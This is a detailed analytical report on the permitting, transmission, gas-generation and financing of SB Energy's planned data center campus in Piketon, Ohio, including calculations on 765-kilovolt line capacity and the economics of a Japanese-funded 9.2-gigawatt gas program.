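SB Energy applied for the state certification on 28 May through a subsidiary, SE DC DevCo, for land that drains partly into Little Beaver Creek and partly into the Scioto River. The company attached ecological surveys, assessments of individual streams and wetlands, the Corps's rulings on which waters fall under federal law, and an "antidegradation analysis", which compares the damage that alternative layouts would do. But the form lists no files for the tables of stream and wetland impacts, for consultation with federal wildlife officials on endangered species, or for a plan to compensate for damage.

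The Ohio EPA requires impact tables in a complete application, and it found this one incomplete in July. SB Energy could hardly have filled in the tables properly, because it had not decided where the buildings would go. Forster found two layouts in the application. One has clusters of smaller buildings and would avoid streams and wetlands. The other has fewer clusters of much larger buildings and would do the most damage. SB Energy preferred neither, and a spokesperson said it would work out a final layout during permitting.

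The August leases make the first layout look less likely, because buildings with 472 megawatts of computing each are much more likely to be the large ones than the small ones.

The state review had progressed by November. WKKJ reported that a public event on a water permit took place at the Pike County YMCA on 4 November, and one source listed an Ohio EPA antidegradation hearing in Piketon for 12 November. WKKJ could not confirm the hearing and later thought the agency had probably rescheduled it. Ohio EPA normally holds such a hearing before it decides on certification, so the certification was probably still pending in early December.

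In late November, the Permitting Dashboard showed two of the four processes complete in the federal review under FAST-41, the permit-coordination program. The Corps still has to complete its environmental assessment and make its permit decision. On 28 September, the Permitting Council's executive director agreed to the Corps's postponement to 29 January 2027, so the late-December date in Data Center Frontier is outdated.

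FAST-41 probably helps less than its advertised record suggests. The Permitting Council reports that projects in the program reach a final decision nearly 18 months sooner than comparable ones outside it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program*. But that figure is for "records of decision", which conclude full environmental impact statements. The Corps is doing a shorter environmental assessment for Piketon, with only eight months between SB Energy's application on 27 May and the January deadline.

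Endangered species rules could affect the construction schedule. SB Energy told the Permitting Council that it was consulting the US Fish and Wildlife Service about the northern long-eared bat and other bats that may live on the site. These bats roost in trees in summer, and the service usually advises developers in Ohio to cut trees only between October and the end of March. If that applies here, a permit on 29 January would leave two months for clearing, while a permit in April would require SB Energy to wait until October or negotiate an exception.

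The January decision may not cover the gas plant. In its request to join FAST-41, SB Energy asked for help with a complex that included gas-fired plants, and the Permitting Council announced a project with "new power generation". But the dashboard's description of the two data center buildings mentions no power plant. Plants built to serve data centers have their own permit requirements (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If Portsmouth Gas DevCo has to fill federally protected wetlands, it will probably need a separate Corps permit, and we could infer little from the January date about when it could start.

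How much wetland the plant itself would affect is also uncertain. Oil & Gas Watch reports that "the complex" would take up 1,501 acres, nearly 14 of them wetlands, but one gas plant needs far less land than that. Competitive Power Ventures needs about 150 acres for its 1,450-megawatt plant, and the 1,350-megawatt plant at Millersport will share 122 acres with a large battery installation. At the same density, the PORTS Energy Center would need fewer than 200 acres. The 14 acres of wetlands must belong mostly or entirely to a larger area, and a careful layout might keep the power plant out of them.

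### Objections to the plant

Oil & Gas Watch is mainly concerned about the people who would breathe the plant's pollution. It cites state data showing that Pike County has the ninth-highest cancer rate among Ohio's 88 counties, and about 54 percent of the people within three miles have low incomes. The cancer rate predates the plant and is not enough to show how much harm the new emissions would do. But it is a reason to ask for local air modeling that counts existing pollution as well as the plant's own, which a major-source air permit normally requires.

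The climate objection concerns Ohio's gas plants as a group. In an event notice published as Columbus Free Press' *Testimony and Commenting Workshop* (2026), the campaign group Save Ohio Parks counted 5,300 megawatts of gas plants for data centers that companies had proposed or regulators had approved in a year, plus 9,200 megawatts at the Portsmouth site. It put their combined emissions at up to 84.3 million tons a year. If every plant ran constantly, that would be 0.66 tons per megawatt-hour, more than even the inefficient simple-cycle turbines in the table would emit. The group may have included methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. At the PORTS Energy Center's implied rate of 0.58 tons, the total would be about 74 million tons, and with combined-cycle plants about 50 million. All of these totals assume constant operation, so they are upper limits rather than forecasts.

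According to Forster, residents of southeast Ohio have raised more local worries about data centers in general, including their demand for energy and water, pollution from backup generators, and the effect of huge buildings on the look and character of rural places. Forster also notes the counterargument that heavy industry would be nothing new in Piketon, because the uranium plant was a massive facility that needed a lot of energy and water. That argument is weaker for the gas plant than for the data centers, because the coal stations that powered enrichment stood outside Pike County.

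SB Energy's replies have mostly been about the campus as a whole. The company told Forster that it would settle the layout during permitting, and it told the Permitting Council that the project would bring jobs back to Appalachian Ohio and pay for grid upgrades that would also benefit others beyond the campus. These replies don't address the objection to the turbines' emissions. SB Energy could address it by committing to finish the combined-cycle equipment by a certain date or by limiting how many hours the simple-cycle units run. Ohio EPA could write a limit on hours into the air permit.

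Opponents of the plant can testify on 10 December, but only within limits. At the hearings for the two plants approved in November, witnesses testified under oath for up to three minutes each. The Siting Board also has no authority over data centers, so testimony about the computing campus would be largely irrelevant. Objectors at Millersport asked Ohio EPA to reject the plant or at least restrict it, and the Siting Board later approved it.

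Critics argue that Ohio is more lenient toward gas than toward renewable energy. Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash* noted that renewable projects in the state have been denied or blocked because of local objections. A 2021 law lets Ohio counties keep large wind and solar farms out of designated areas but gives them no such power over gas plants. Opponents in Pike County therefore have a better chance of winning conditions on the PORTS Energy Center than of stopping it.

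## The 765-kilovolt line from Gavin to the campus

The campus depends on unbuilt transmission lines for power beyond its first 800 megawatts. AEP Ohio wants to build three of them at 765 kilovolts, the highest voltage in use in the United States. The one furthest along would run about 50 miles, from the Gavin substation near the Ohio River at Cheshire in Gallia County to a new substation called Baku, off Wakefield Mound Road in Pike County.

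### Three lines and $4.2 billion

The line to Gavin is one of three in what AEP calls the Piketon Area Improvements Project. AEP Ohio also lists a line running south to Hanging Rock in Lawrence County and another running north through Ross County to Adkins in Pickaway County. All three would meet at Baku.

The three lines almost certainly have one circuit each, although AEP's project pages do not give the number of circuits. A circuit is a set of three conductors that work together and usually fail together. Some towers carry two circuits, but American utilities build 765-kilovolt lines with one circuit per row of towers, and the 200-foot right-of-way AEP wants is the usual width for that design.

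The Gavin line and the Baku substation would together cost about $1.1 billion, according to the Ohio Farm Bureau. That is over $21 million a mile, compared with very roughly $5 million to $8 million a mile for recently planned 765-kilovolt lines elsewhere in the country, or $250 million to $400 million for this distance. Most of the remaining cost is presumably for the substation, where transformers have to lower the voltage for the campus. A large transformer bank of this class handles about 2.25 gigawatts, so a 10-gigawatt load would need five of them and at least one spare.

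AEP's public pages do not break down the other $3.1 billion. Some of it is for the line to Hanging Rock, which involves building about 33 miles of new line, rebuilding 7 miles of existing 765-kilovolt line and relocating 3 miles. The Department of Energy (2026) said in March that the $4.2 billion would pay for new 765-kilovolt lines and four substations. Those four may be Baku, Gavin, Hanging Rock and Adkins, though the department could also have been counting new substations on the campus.

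The $4.2 billion may not cover the line to Adkins. The Farm Bureau's page describes a project of two lines, so AEP may have added the third, to Adkins, after it announced the total. AEP has also announced plans with a partner to build about 300 miles of 765-kilovolt line elsewhere in Ohio through a joint company, Grid Growth Ventures. That is a separate project with its own budget.

### Why 765 kilovolts

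A three-phase line carries power P = √3 × V × I, where V is the voltage and I is the current in each conductor. It loses 3 × I² × R as heat, where R is the resistance of one conductor from end to end.

Suppose AEP wanted to send 5 gigawatts over 51 miles, and each conductor had a resistance of 1 ohm, which is about right for a thick bundle of cables. At 345 kilovolts the current would be 8,370 amperes and the loss 210 megawatts, or 4.2 percent. At 765 kilovolts the current falls to 3,770 amperes and the loss to 43 megawatts, or 0.9 percent. The difference is more than a quarter of what one of the campus's buildings would draw. (No ordinary 345-kilovolt line could carry 8,370 amperes without overheating, so the comparison only isolates the effect of voltage.)

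Heat is often not what limits a long line, however. The voltage at the far end also has to stay up, and that depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields around the conductors without doing any work. The electric field supplies reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, and the magnetic field absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. At one particular load the two cancel, and the voltage stays level along the whole line with no outside help. Engineers call this the natural loading, or surge impedance loading:

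natural loading = V² / Z

Z, the surge impedance, depends on the size and spacing of the conductors and is usually between 250 and 300 ohms. At 290 ohms, a 345-kilovolt line has a natural loading of about 410 megawatts. A 765-kilovolt line has more conductors in each bundle, which lowers Z to around 250 ohms, and its natural loading is about 2,340 megawatts.

### Does one line carry six times as much?

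In its March announcement, AEP Ohio said that a 765-kilovolt line "can move six times more energy than a 345-kV line". This is about right for long lines, where the ratio by natural loading is 5.7. The higher voltage accounts for a factor of 4.9, and the larger cable bundles account for the rest. AEP's newest design, with six cables per bundle, has a natural loading of about 2,400 megawatts, which brings the ratio very close to six.

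The line to Gavin is short, though, and short lines can run well above their natural loading because voltage sags less over a short distance. Planners estimate how far above using the St. Clair curve, which an engineer at AEP's predecessor company published in 1953. According to the curve, a 50-mile line can carry about three times its natural loading, while a 300-mile line can carry only about its natural loading.

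| | 345 kV | 765 kV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural loading | about 410 MW | about 2,340 MW | 5.7 |
| Three times natural loading, for a 50-mile line | about 1,200 MW | about 7,000 MW | 5.7 |
| Practical limit at 50 miles | about 1,200 MW | about 5,300 MW | 4.4 |

The practical limit is lower at 765 kilovolts because the switches and breakers at the ends of such a line are commonly rated at 4,000 amperes, which is 5,300 megawatts at that voltage. With 5,000-ampere equipment, the limit would be 6,600 megawatts and the ratio 5.5. AEP's factor of six is therefore somewhat high for this line, but not enough to change the case for building it. Even with two 345-kilovolt circuits on each tower, AEP would need three rows of towers across Jackson County to match one row at 765 kilovolts.

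Using 765 kilovolts is also more practical for AEP, which has operated lines at that voltage since 1969 and already has Gavin and Hanging Rock on that network. A line at any other voltage would need another set of very large transformers at the far end.

### How many circuits 10 gigawatts would need

A load needs one more circuit than it takes to carry all of its power, so that the remaining circuits can take over when any one fails. Grid planners call this the N-1 rule.

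At the practical limit of 5.3 gigawatts per circuit, two circuits could carry 10 gigawatts, so the campus would need three, with one as a spare. At natural loading, five circuits would be needed to carry the power, so the campus would need six. With 345-kilovolt lines at their 50-mile limit, it would need ten.

AEP's three lines match the lower figure for 765 kilovolts, so its engineers seem to be planning for a campus that can draw nearly all its power from elsewhere. If one failed, the other two would have little spare capacity. They would carry an average of about 5 gigawatts each, more than twice their natural loading, and a line as long as the one to Gavin would absorb a net 900 megavars or so of reactive power. That is six times what the STATCOM planned for the Monza station can supply, so Baku will need a lot of voltage-support equipment of its own. The two lines also wouldn't share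 the power evenly, because more of it would flow through the one with lower impedance, and that line would reach its limit first.

The actual load may be a little below 10 gigawatts. *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line* (Salley, 2026) reports that PJM has filed an agreement tying the project to roughly 9,570 megawatts of data center demand with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. If that demand covers all 17 buildings, each would draw about 563 megawatts, and the ratio of total power to IT load would be 1.19. Two surviving lines would then have a combined margin of about 1 gigawatt.

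### What generation beside the campus changes

A power plant next to the campus reduces the power the lines have to bring in. The table assumes a 10-gigawatt load and includes the extra circuit that the N-1 rule requires.

| Gas generation running beside the campus | Power the lines must bring | Circuits at 5.3 GW each | Circuits at natural loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 GW | 3 | 6 |
| PORTS Energy Center, 1.77 GW | 8.2 GW | 3 | 5 |
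| All 9.2 GW | 0.8 GW | 2 | 2 |

The last row is too optimistic because power plants fail and need maintenance far more often than transmission lines do. If a fifth of the gas capacity were out of service, the lines would have to bring in 2.6 gigawatts. One 765-kilovolt line could comfortably carry that much if the other failed, so AEP could probably manage with two lines if all the gas plants were beside the campus.

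But the gas plants will not all be beside the campus. Salley reports that PJM's filing places gas-fired generation at the Gavin end of the line. Power from there has to travel the same 51 miles as power from any other plant on AEP's network, so it doesn't reduce the number of circuits the campus needs. If the Gavin line failed, those plants would have to send their output through the rest of the 765-kilovolt network and into Baku from Hanging Rock or Adkins. This is probably the main reason AEP wants three lines for a project that is supposed to bring its own generation.

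The order of construction also matters. In a fact sheet dated 10 June, AEP Ohio scheduled the Gavin line to enter service in late 2028, slightly earlier than the 2029 date it gave in March. The line to Hanging Rock is several months behind. AEP held public meetings on it in late September, whereas meetings on the Gavin line began in the spring. At the Gavin line's pace, the board would decide on the Hanging Rock line around mid-2027, and it would open around mid-2029.

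Until then, the campus could lose its 5.3-gigawatt line at any moment, so AEP could count on only as much of that capacity as the existing 345-kilovolt network or turbines already running nearby could replace at once. According to the Department of Energy's fact sheet, the project "will temporarily reduce its electricity use" or supply backup power to the local grid in emergencies. If SB Energy and OpenAI accept equipment that cuts off the computers within a fraction of a second when the line trips, AEP could connect much more load in 2028 than the N-1 rule would otherwise allow. Neither company has announced such an arrangement.

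### PJM's review

A PJM spokesperson told the trade magazine *POWER* that PJM did not know about the project before the Trump administration announced it. An Energy Central commentator who had worked closely with PJM for nine years discussed the report in April. He or she called it "extremely unusual, and frankly, unrealistic" to add about 10 gigawatts of generation and as much load without notifying the grid operator or completing studies. PJM had in fact seen AEP's 800-megawatt request in February, but that was less than a tenth of the project's total.

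Ohio then looked for a faster way through PJM's process. On 15 June, Sarah Parrot, the federal energy advocate of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, wrote to PJM's chief executive to request the "state agreement approach". The letter attracted no public attention for almost three months, until Marcellus Drilling News reported on it in *Ohio Uses NJ Wind Tool to Fast-Track Piketon Gas/AI Power Lines* (2026). That week, Ohio's request was the first planning item on a PJM committee agenda (PJM, 2026).

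PJM normally adds a line to its regional plan because the grid would otherwise be unreliable or needlessly expensive to run. Under the state agreement approach, a state can also ask PJM to plan lines that serve the state's own policy if it accepts responsibility for the cost, which SB Energy has promised to cover in Ohio. New Jersey, the first state to use this approach, invited developers to propose competing designs for connecting offshore wind farms. In Ohio, AEP had announced the voltage, budget and builder three months before Parrot's letter, so PJM seems to be testing an existing plan rather than looking for one.

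On 13 October, PJM filed the signed study agreement with FERC. The agreement covers the lines, the data center load and about 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation as one project, which PJM calls "Flagship" (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). It also lets the gas plants bypass PJM's interconnection queue, where new power plants can wait for years, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026).

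Studying the line, the generation and the campus together makes good engineering sense, because whether the line to Gavin overloads depends on how much generation is connected at each end and how much power the campus draws. Engineers who studied any one of these alone would have to guess at the others. The argument against a combined study is that it is unfair to developers who joined the queue years ago and have to wait while a project with political backing does not.

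The agreement commits PJM to a study but does not approve the lines. FERC usually has 60 days to act on this kind of filing, so it would decide around 12 December. PJM's engineers will have to model the grid with each line and large generator out of service in turn, and then with a second failure after operators have adjusted to the first. In January, PJM (2026) warned that various pairs of failures would cause widespread voltage problems in the nearby Columbus area, which depends on two main 765-kilovolt lines for power from the region, and that these problems would get worse through 2032 as demand grows. If two of the three lines at Baku failed, the remaining line would supply 5.3 gigawatts. The campus would then have to shut down about half its load or make up the difference with turbines on its side of the failed lines.

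The line to Adkins runs toward Columbus, so it could help the city by giving power another route in. It could also worsen conditions there if the campus draws power south during an emergency. PJM's study should show which effect is larger.

### The route and the landowners

AEP began telling landowners about the Gavin line in the spring. Arnold reported in *Jackson Pike Scioto Vinton counties, Ohio*, an update for Farm Bureau members, that the company had sent preliminary information to owners who might be affected and had scheduled public meetings. The boards at AEP's open house showed a network of "study segments", short alternative stretches that AEP Ohio would combine into one route based on feasibility and public comments. Some ran beside existing transmission lines. Data Center Frontier reported that by August the company had picked its preferred route after field surveys and public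 feedback.

From Baku, the route passes through Scioto, Union and Marion townships in Pike County, crosses southern Jackson County and continues through Huntington, Morgan and Cheshire townships in Gallia County. Part of the route still follows an existing line, which avoids opening a new corridor through more properties but gives some owners a second row of towers.

Those towers would be steel lattice structures 155 to 200 feet high. A strip 200 feet wide and 51 miles long covers about 1,240 acres. AEP would normally pay for an easement, a permanent right to build and maintain the line, rather than buy the land. The owner could usually keep farming or grazing underneath but could not put up buildings or let trees grow tall. If an owner refuses, an Ohio utility can ask a court to grant the easement and set the price.

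People who live along lines like this usually object to the view, the loss of woodland, damage to fields and drainage during construction, lower property values, and the crackling of the wires in wet weather. Organized opposition to this line has come from three environmental groups: the Ohio Environmental Council, the Buckeye Environmental Network and Save Ohio Parks. Salley reported that they arranged an online session on 20 October and another at a brewery in Jackson on 27 October. The Jackson session was to end half an hour before the Ohio Power Siting Board's public hearing in the same town.

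AEP's replies mostly describe benefits to the wider region. It says that the customer will pay, that construction will bring jobs and tax revenue, and that the added capacity will support future growth. It also says that public comments helped shape the route. The Department of Energy adds that SB Energy will make spare transmission capacity available to others. These are reasonable answers for someone in Columbus who worries about electricity rates, but they offer much less to a farmer in Jackson County who would have a 155-foot tower in a hayfield. The farmer would get an easement payment and some influence over the tower's exact location.

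Before the siting board can certify a transmission line, Ohio law requires it to find that the line is needed, that it does the least environmental harm considering the alternatives, and that it serves the public interest. The board must also consider the effect on protected farmland. A lease for 8 gigawatts of computing is strong evidence of need. Opponents could argue that a line for one private customer fails the public-interest test, but the board has recently approved gas plants that serve only a data center.

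AEP may have more difficulty with another legal requirement, which is that the board must find the line consistent with regional plans for the grid. PJM has not finished the study that would put the line into those plans. The board could wait for PJM or approve the line on condition that PJM accepts it.

In early December the case, number 26-0426-EL-BTX, was still open. AEP expects a decision in early 2027 and wants to start construction immediately afterward, so a slow ruling or an appeal would delay the start. Much of the route crosses wooded hills, where crews have to clear trees before building. If the seasonal limits on tree cutting that protect bats apply here too, a decision in March instead of January could delay much of the clearing until autumn.

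## The full 9.2-gigawatt gas program and its fuel

The PORTS Energy Center would supply 1.77 of the 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation planned for the campus. For the other 7.4 gigawatts, Japan has promised the money and SoftBank says it has reserved turbines, but as of early December there was no public sign of a siting application. Developers usually pick a site before they look for money, but this program started with the money because it came out of a tariff negotiation.

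### The trade agreement

In July 2025 the United States agreed to charge a 15 percent tariff on most Japanese imports, instead of the 25 percent it had threatened. In return Japan pledged up to $550 billion for American projects. On 4 September the two governments signed a memorandum on the details.

Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* sets out the terms of Japan's funding. A committee under the US commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president alone chooses among them. For each project, the United States then sets up a company that it controls, and Japan has at least 45 business days to decide whether to pay. If Japan refuses, the United States can take a larger share of the profits and raise tariffs again.

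The Commerce Department announced the first three projects, worth a total of $36 billion, on 17 February 2026. The Ohio gas program made up more than nine-tenths of that amount. The other two were an oil export terminal off Texas and a synthetic diamond factory in Georgia. Two days later, officials in Pike and Scioto counties still had no information on where the plant would go.

Three days after the announcement, the US Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs that had led Japan to negotiate. Kowalski's *Trump deal for a $33B gas megaplant in Ohio faces huge hurdles* raised the possibility that SoftBank would back out if the tariff threat disappeared. SoftBank hasn't done so thus far, and Japanese lenders signed their first loan for the Ohio program two months after the ruling. Gregory Auclair of the Peterson Institute, an international economics think tank, said in Gearino's *A massive,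 Trump-backed power plant may be too big to succeed* that one reason is Japan's dependence on the United States for its security as well. Auclair was less confident about what a new American administration would do after January 2029.

### Raising and repaying $33.3 billion

Most of the money should come from loans. The main lender is the government-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC). According to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026), the bank agreed on 17 April to lend about $630 million to Japan Invest 3 LLC, an American company it had set up with its own equity. Private banks are lending alongside JBIC, bringing the total to about $1.885 billion. NEXI, a Japanese state insurer, covers the private banks' loans. Japan Invest 3 then invests the money in the gas program.

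That first installment is less than 6 percent of the $33.3 billion. At the program's average cost, it would pay for about half a gigawatt. Gearino wrote that the plant "already has full funding", but the full amount has only been promised. Japan will make further loans as the work progresses, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment*, so the loans will probably stop if the program stalls.

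Japan also has to raise the money in dollars. JBIC (2026) lists 21.5 trillion yen of additional lending capacity, budgeted or requested, for the whole initiative. At 155 yen to the dollar, that is about $140 billion, a quarter of what Japan pledged. In August, Citibank and JPMorgan Chase joined JBIC in lending $4.61 billion for gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas. Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* (2026) linked the joint lending to the large amount of dollars these projects require. The Ohio program will have to compete with these projects for the remaining dollar funding.

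The two governments split the cash from each project equally until Japan has recovered its principal and an agreed amount of interest. After that, 90 percent goes to the United States and 10 percent to Japan.

This makes the plants expensive to pay off. Suppose Japan charges 5 percent interest and wants its $33.3 billion back over 20 years:

1. Japan needs about $2.7 billion a year.
2. The United States takes an equal share, so the plants have to clear $5.3 billion a year after paying for fuel and upkeep.
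3. Running 90 percent of the time, 9.2 gigawatts would produce 72.5 million megawatt-hours a year, so each megawatt-hour has to clear about $74.
4. Gas at $3.50 per million Btu adds about $23, for a total near $100.

An ordinary lender with first claim on all the cash would need $37 per megawatt-hour instead of $74. Wholesale energy in PJM averaged roughly $50 per megawatt-hour in 2025. The plants would also earn something for being available at peak times, but probably not enough to bring the total to $74. Either the campus pays well above the market price for this power or Japan waits much longer than 20 years to get its money back.

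### Who would own and run the plants

Reports have named SB Energy, Japan and the US government as the owner, and official documents have also changed over the year:

| Document | 2026 | Role described |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department fact sheet | February | SB Energy operates the plant |
| Department of Energy release | March | SB Energy plans to build it |
| JBIC loan notice | May | Japan Invest 3 invests in it |
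| SB Energy's registration statement | September | SB Energy expects neither to own nor to operate it |
| Pike County term sheet | November | SB Energy and "other project stakeholders" develop it |

The registration statement deserves the most weight on SB Energy's role, because a company that misleads investors in such a filing can be sued. Its figures also show that SB Energy will not own the 9.2-gigawatt gas program, although headlines in February implied that it would. Quartr, a service that summarizes company filings, lists 5.5 gigawatts of power plants that SB Energy operates, is building or has under contract, which is too little to include the program.

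The most likely owner is a company controlled by the US government, as the memorandum prescribes for each project. That fits the funding arrangement, since a Japanese-funded company invests in the program but doesn't build it. It also fits SB Energy's statement to the Permitting Council that the gas plants were "awarded funding by the Department of Commerce". Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis concluded that Japan is in effect making a loan, not taking ownership. However, Marshall and Camacho (2026), in *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects*, described similar plants that the energy company NextEra will build in Texas and Pennsylvania as "jointly owned by Japan and the United States". Japan Invest 3 could well hold a minority stake in Ohio too. Neither government has published an ownership agreement that would settle the question.

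A SoftBank affiliate will probably run the plants. In October 2025 the two governments listed companies interested in projects under the agreement. SoftBank's entry covered designing, procuring, operating and maintaining large-scale power infrastructure, worth up to $25 billion.

No one has announced a buyer for the output either. SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, promised in August to "generate an electron for an electron", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). The power would pass through the PJM grid, so the plants' output would be matched to the campus's use through contracts. A long-term contract with OpenAI or its electricity supplier would give the plants a steady income. Without one, the owner's income and Japan's repayment would depend on PJM's market prices.

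SB Energy has also promised to make spare generation available to other customers. It doesn't expect to own the plants, so it can keep that promise only if their owner agrees.

### Why the plants cost $3,600 per kilowatt

The $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts works out to $3,620 per kilowatt. Ric O'Connell, who runs the grid-advisory nonprofit GridLab, told Gearino that this was two to three times what a combined-cycle plant cost two years earlier. An older estimate for the same site, in the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative's *Combined Cycle Gas Turbine (CCGT) Facility*, was lower still, at $900 million for a 1-gigawatt plant, or $900 per kilowatt.

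Those prices are out of date because turbines, transformers and labor have become much more expensive. By 2025, American developers were commonly quoting $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt for new combined-cycle plants. Even these higher prices leave over $1,100 per kilowatt of the program's cost unexplained, and the gap is larger if the program includes many simple-cycle turbines, which are cheaper to build.

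The $33.3 billion budget may cover more than power plants. JBIC describes the project as gas generation "and related transmission infrastructure", so the budget could include the $4.2 billion for AEP's lines. The Department of Energy says SB Energy is paying for those lines but doesn't say where SB Energy gets the money. The budget may also cover more than 9.2 gigawatts of plants, since PJM's study agreement is for about 10.2 gigawatts of gas. It may also include interest during construction, which would add about 12 percent if spending is spread evenly over four years and the interest rate is 6 percent.

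| Assumption, each added to the one above | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| $33.3 billion buys 9.2 GW | $3,620 |
| The total includes $4.2 billion of transmission | $3,160 |
| It buys 10.2 GW | $2,850 |
| It includes 12 percent interest during construction | $2,550 |

Under all three assumptions, the price is near the top of the normal range. But I don't expect all three to hold, and at least part of the difference is probably a premium for speed. Dennis Wamsted, an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, told Kowalski that SB Energy might get turbines early by paying other companies to delay their own projects. The figure could also be a generous upper limit, since the governments announced it before the plants had a design.

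Wamsted couldn't see how power from such plants would compete with renewables and batteries, and O'Connell expects the program to shrink or die once President Trump leaves office. Buyers will pay so much for power, O'Connell said, that "you're going to see stupid stuff happening". The price would be hard to justify for ordinary utility customers, but OpenAI has more reason to pay it. Industry estimates for a complete AI data center, including chips, run from about $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so power plants at $3.6 billion per gigawatt would add 6 to 10 percent. A company that has spent that much on computers loses more by leaving them idle for a year than by overpaying for turbines.

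### Turbines and their makers

The largest gas turbines sold in the United States produce about 430 megawatts each, or about 640 with a steam turbine attached. Generating 9.2 gigawatts would take about 15 of them in combined-cycle plants or more than 20 in simple-cycle plants. Three companies make most turbines of this size: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. In March, Wamsted said the companies were almost sold out through 2029 or 2030.

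An SB Energy spokesperson told Gearino in the spring that SoftBank had reserved enough turbines for the program from "multiple sources including GE Vernova." On 27 August, an SB Energy executive told the *Columbus Dispatch* that the turbines for the first phase had already been bought, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Massive OH Project Has Its Turbines; Changes the Utica Gas Math* (2026).

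A reservation is a weaker commitment than a purchase, because the customer pays a deposit for a production slot and can usually give it up by forfeiting some of the money. The first plant looks fairly likely to get its turbines. For the later plants, SoftBank has an option on turbines, with no public delivery dates, and Timothy Fox of the research firm ClearView Energy Partners wanted to know which models they were. Developers who can't get the best turbines sometimes settle for less efficient ones, which would raise the fuel bill for decades.

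Japanese manufacturers hope for a large part of the work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Japanese companies would supply gas turbines, transformers and cooling systems for American projects, according to S&P Global. The Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Joint Fact Sheet for Japan-U.S. Investment* (2025) lists the interest of individual companies. Mitsubishi Electric offered generators and transmission equipment worth up to $30 billion, and Toshiba offered transformers and substation equipment worth up to $25 billion. GE Vernova's entry, for turbines and grid equipment, was also $25 billion. These sums are for business the companies would like to do across the whole initiative, not orders for Ohio.

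SB Energy later announced a "Portsmouth Consortium" of Japanese and American suppliers and banks that aim to take part in the Ohio project. JBIC has confirmed only that some Japanese companies are interested in supplying the project. JBIC classes its loan as "untied", which normally means the borrower doesn't have to buy from Japanese companies.

### The plants after the first

JBIC committed its money before the turbine locations were final, which its guidelines allow if the environmental review follows later. The project questionnaire in JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026), published on 29 May, describes up to 9.2 gigawatts on about 2,000 acres of private land and parcels in and near the old uranium plant. The developer had prepared no environmental permit package because "the exact location of the gas turbines is not finalized yet". It also marked the amount of groundwater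 pumping, land clearing and logging as undecided.

The same report says JBIC expects no significant harm to critical habitats. Without turbine locations, that can't mean very much.

Oil & Gas Watch reported in November that the later plants were still only planned. They can skip PJM's queue under the October study agreement, but they still need sites, state certificates and air permits. If permits take a year and building a combined-cycle plant takes three and a half, a developer who applied in mid-2027 would open the plant around the end of 2031. Applying after the start of 2028 would push the opening past mid-2032, and OpenAI's last buildings are due within months of that date. Simple-cycle turbines could be running about two years sooner.

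The Trump administration wants the campus running before it leaves office in January 2029. Susan Tierney, an adviser at the consulting firm Analysis Group with decades of experience in energy regulation, found it difficult to imagine the project complete by then. Construction times support her doubt for everything except simple-cycle plants that are already close to a permit. Officials still support the project, and in October Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, was in Cincinnati promoting the $33 billion investment (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

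The Department of Energy did not explain in March what would supply the remaining 0.8 of the 10 gigawatts. It is probably gas as well, since the department promised "at least 9.2 GW" from gas. SB Energy began as a solar and battery developer, but the 10.2 gigawatts of gas in PJM's study agreement would cover all 10 without solar farms. Oklo, a nuclear startup, plans 1.2 gigawatts of reactors in Pike County, but those are for the social media company Meta. The announced Japanese money is for 9.2 gigawatts, so if the extra gigawatt is gas, its funding is unclear.

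The gap between 9.2 and 10 gigawatts also matches the 800 megawatts that the campus will take from the existing grid in its first phase. The 9.2 figure may be the 10 gigawatts of demand minus that grid power. If so, the department was wrong to promise 10 gigawatts of *new* generation.

### How much gas the plants would burn

A combined-cycle plant typically burns about 6.5 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour. At full output, 9.2 gigawatts of these plants would produce 220,800 megawatt-hours a day and burn 1.435 trillion Btu. At about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, that is close to 1.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day. Fox's figure of 1.2 billion is based on the plants running 90 percent of the time. Less efficient simple-cycle turbines would burn more gas, reaching 1.9 billion cubic feet a day if they supplied all 9.2 gigawatts at 38 percent efficiency.

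Ohio produced 5.9 billion cubic feet a day in 2024, so the program would use the equivalent of a fifth to a quarter of the state's output. Gas producers can probably meet that demand. Jimmy Stewart, president of the Ohio Gas Association, told Kowalski that Ohio already exports much of its gas and that its power plants can also buy from other states. The Marcellus and Utica shale formations, which extend under Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, form the country's most productive gas region. The Barron's article *A Gargantuan Natural Gas Plant Is Planned for Ohio* named two of the largest producers there, EQT and Expand Energy, as possible beneficiaries.

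The program looks larger relative to Ohio's gas consumption. Pipeline & Gas Journal reported a forecast that the state's gas demand would grow by more than 30 percent over the next decade, or about 1.2 billion cubic feet a day. The campus's plants alone could account for that much growth.

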